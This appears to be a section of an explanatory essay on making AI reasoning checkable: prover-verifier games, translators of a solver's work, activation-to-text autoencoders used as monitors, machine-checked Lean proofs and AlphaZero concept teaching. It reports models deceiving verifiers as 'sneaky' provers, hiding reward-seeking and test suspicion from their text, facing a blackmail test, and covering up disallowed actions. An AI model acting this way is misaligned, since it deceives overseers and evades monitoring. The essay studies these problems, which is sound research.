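Much of the conflict between readable and faithful reasoning arises because the model computes with the same text that people use to judge it. Developers could instead let the model compute in whatever way works best and give people something else to rely on. Summaries and two-sided arguments are simple attempts at this, but neither necessarily reflects what the model did. More ambitious methods train models to write checkable solutions, translate internal activity into text, check results by machine, or teach people what the model has learned.

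### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one of OpenAI's models to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. They adapted a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. The large model, the prover, solves school mathematics problems, and the small one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prompt tells the prover whether to be helpful or sneaky, meaning whether the solution it tries to get the verifier to accept should be correct or incorrect.

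The aim is to meet two conditions from the theory of proof systems.

- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are right, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trying to fool it.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both conditions hold. Real networks can only approximate this, so training proceeds in rounds.

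1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones for the same problem.
2. The prover trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning, in both roles.
3. The new solutions, including the deceptive ones, join the verifier's training examples, and both models start the next round from their original weights.

The prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above or below the batch average.

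| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful prover, 0.8 above average | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sneaky prover, 0.8 above average | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Either prover, average or below | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover can therefore receive less reward for a correct but unconvincing solution than for a wrong but convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the prover's two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to spot mistakes.

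The researchers tested whether the method helped people by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. They first tested a prover trained only to get correct answers. It became accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways and later wrote largely unintelligible text. Contractors judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately than those it had written before training, especially on problems it could not reliably solve.

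The game had a better effect. Over successive rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged those solutions about as well as the untrained prover's, although the trained prover solved many more problems. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, which suggests that people can fall for the same tricks as a small model, but that result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed.

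The helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the two provers' accuracies at 60% and 80%, respectively. The loss is much larger than the one DeepSeek-AI found when it rewarded a model for keeping to one language, but the requirement was also much stricter, since the prover had to satisfy a verifier that kept learning from attempts to mislead it.

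The size of the verifier matters too. The method worked when training the verifier had taken between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computation used to train the prover. With a verifier ten times smaller than the low end of that range, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. Kirchner and colleagues did not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

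They think they may have overestimated the tax, because the model did its work in the same text that people checked. A model that could work privately first might lose less accuracy. They also say that a checkable solution lets someone test an answer while ignoring how the model reached it. They did not test faithfulness. The method needs problems with known answers, and they tried it on only one fairly easy set.

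### A solver and a separate translator

Kim and Lee followed the suggestion to let the model work privately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the solver, solely to get right answers, and then stopped training it. A second Llama model, the translator, learned to turn the solver's text into a solution that a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier would accept. A "sneaky" version of the translator received the right answer so that it could avoid it and argue for a wrong one.

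| | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver's work after translation | 56.9% |
| One prover trained in a version of the older game | 22.3% |

Translation barely reduced accuracy, but the design nearly guarantees this because the translator was rewarded only if it kept the solver's final answer. It did so 99.8% of the time. The comparison with the older game is also less favourable to the new method than it looks. Kim and Lee's single prover fell almost 35 points behind the solver, while the gap in the original study was about 20 points. They acknowledge that their prover wrote its proof without reasoning first, which may explain much of the difference.

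The experiment needed to show that the translations are easier to check. The sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, so the verifier had probably improved. The faithful translator's solutions also became shorter and better organized. But Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, so nobody knows whether they help a person catch a wrong answer.

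This design has particular difficulty with wrong answers, because the translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. The reward is meant to discourage convincing arguments for wrong answers, but it only partly does. Suppose the solver is wrong and the translator writes four versions that keep its answer, with convincingness scores of +1.5, +0.2, −0.5 and −1.2 relative to their average. Their rewards are −1.5, −0.2, −2 and −2. The version slightly more convincing than average gets the highest reward, and the two least convincing versions get the lowest. A translator could therefore still learn to make the solver's mistakes look reasonable.

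Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends in the same answer as the solver's text. This is a much weaker requirement than describing the computation. If a solver added the digits of 7,326 to find that it is divisible by 9, a translator could write out the multiplication 9 × 814 instead and still count as faithful.

### Translating internal activity into text

A translator that reads only the solver's text also misses anything the solver leaves out, and leading models now leave out more. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read a model's vectors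 directly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that turns a vector into a short English description. It is built from two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

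1. Researchers record the vector for one token at one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. One copy, the verbalizer, takes this vector as input and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to make the rebuilt vector closer to the original, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make this possible.

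Anthropic explains that researchers cannot mark a description right or wrong directly, because they do not know what the vector encodes. They can measure how much of the vector survives the trip through English. If h is the original vector, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average of all the vectors, the score is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that always guessed the average vector would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The tools that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions left out 20% to 40% of the variation.

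A high score shows that the description carries information about the vector, but not that its sentences are true. The two copies could develop a private code, as a model's reasoning can drift under outcome-based training. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduced this risk by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They then tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

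The descriptions still contained many false claims. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. False claims were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims reduced the reconstruction score more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any single claim was true.

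These errors were easy to find because the researchers could compare the descriptions with the text the model had read. Claims about what the model is "thinking" are harder to check, so the researchers used other methods. In one case, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. A separate analysis of its internal features supported this, showing that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result.

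The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether this changed the model's behaviour. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system's instructions stated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's own vector. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so this is good evidence that the description captured something that affected the choice. However, the set-up was fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the experiment did not appear to replicate on the public version of the model.

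For safety work, the most useful application may be detecting when a model suspects that it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as suspicious if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test. More than 5% of Opus 4.6's responses counted as suspicious on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never expressed suspicion in its text. In a sample of 50 ordinary coding sessions, two (4%) counted as suspicious, and both were about designing evaluations. Making test questions more realistic generally lowered the rate, as expected if the tool detects real suspicion.

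The tool can also miss what the model plainly writes. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the descriptions revealed it. Sampling only 50 tokens was part of the reason, but even descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion omitted it. A description with no sign of a problem is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

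The verbalizer is itself a language model that nobody fully understands, and it may infer things that the vector does not contain. It describes what the model being studied represents at one point, not how that model combines its representations. For the sum 36 + 59, it might output "near 92" and "ends in 5" without showing how the model gets from these to 95. It also takes a lot of compute, since describing each token of a 10,000-token transcript in 500 tokens would require generating about five million tokens.

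Simpler tools can add less content of their own to an account of a model's computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which applies one fixed linear formula at each layer to read out the concepts represented there. In their preliminary tests, it recovered intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. A list of concepts is harder to mistake for a complete explanation than a fluent paragraph is, but it also gives the reader less information.

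Some researchers think that the model's own parts may be easier to understand than the design of these tools implies. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in one Qwen model had one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *I Can See Everything* calls the work important but says that some people have overstated it, because the estimate is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 1.7% that it appears to improve on. Even if the estimate is right, knowing what each part responds to is only a first step towards understanding how the parts produce an answer together.

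Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activity into text. Lindsey says that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgement is reasonable because the tools' false claims can sound as plausible as their true ones. It supports using the tools to suggest what to investigate and another method to confirm what they suggest.

### Checking the result by machine

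For some problems, people can do without an account of the reasoning because a computer can check the result. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that they certified the proof the next day after several independent checks.

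Lean breaks a proof down into elementary steps. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. Because the kernel applies only these rules, a sneaky prover would gain nothing from a plausible style, whereas Kirchner and colleagues had to train their verifier to resist persuasive mistakes. As long as the kernel works correctly, it provides the soundness that a trained verifier can only approximate.

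Nobody has to read the proof for this to work. Reading its 17 million lines at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days, and nobody could understand them at that speed. A 76,000-line version followed on November 25, which a person could read at the same speed in less than three days. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he confirmed this version by computer too. The shorter proof doesn't make the theorem more certain, but it gives mathematicians a better chance of learning why it is true.

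People still have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. If someone defined the function incorrectly, Lean could certify a valid proof of the wrong claim. For a famous theorem, many experts can check a few definitions they already know well. For software, writing the correct statement is often the hard part. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list but requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a proof checker would confirm it.

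The check also doesn't show how the model found the proof. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The theorem would be true whether Claude's written reasoning was clear, misleading or in a private code. This is the strongest case for the advice by Kambhampati and colleagues to check the answer and ignore what the text appears to mean. However, Lindsey mentions attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions, and an agent could do that while producing a valid proof. Most questions that people ask an AI, such as whether to take a job or how to treat a pain, also have no formal statement for a computer to check.

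### Teaching people the machine's concepts

People can know from a certified result that something is true without understanding it any better. Schut and colleagues tried to pass on the understanding itself in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the chess study that Hewitt and colleagues cite. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself rather than from human games, so it could have developed ideas that human players lack.

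The researchers looked for such ideas in AlphaZero's vectors. They took positions in which the program strongly preferred one line of play to another and recorded its vectors along both lines. They then searched for a direction v that separated the two:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step

Here z⁺ is the vector on the preferred line and z⁻ is the vector on the rejected line. Among the directions that met this condition, they favoured those that used few of the vector's components. Each direction was a candidate concept, which they could illustrate with positions that expressed it strongly.

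Many candidates would be familiar to chess players or too obscure to be useful, so the researchers applied two filters. They dropped concepts that vectors from human games could express as well as vectors from AlphaZero's games could. They also trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on the example positions, and kept a concept only if that version improved on new positions involving the same concept. The second filter is also useful by itself, because it shows that the examples convey something a learner can apply elsewhere.

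Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve some of the positions, studied others with AlphaZero's moves, and finally attempted new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. They received no explanation in words, so the study avoided giving them a fluent but false account.

Four players are a very small sample, and they may have improved partly because they got used to the type of position. The method also suits chess unusually well, because AlphaZero is so strong that its move can serve as the right answer, and grandmasters can learn a great deal from moves alone. Few users of a language model have comparable expertise, and learning a concept takes far longer than reading an answer.

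A grandmaster who chooses AlphaZero's move may not have learned AlphaZero's concept. The player might conclude from the examples that giving up a pawn is worthwhile when it restricts the enemy king, while the direction in AlphaZero's vectors tracks another feature that usually occurs in the same positions. The two ideas would lead to the same moves in most tests, so researchers would need positions where they lead to different moves to tell them apart.
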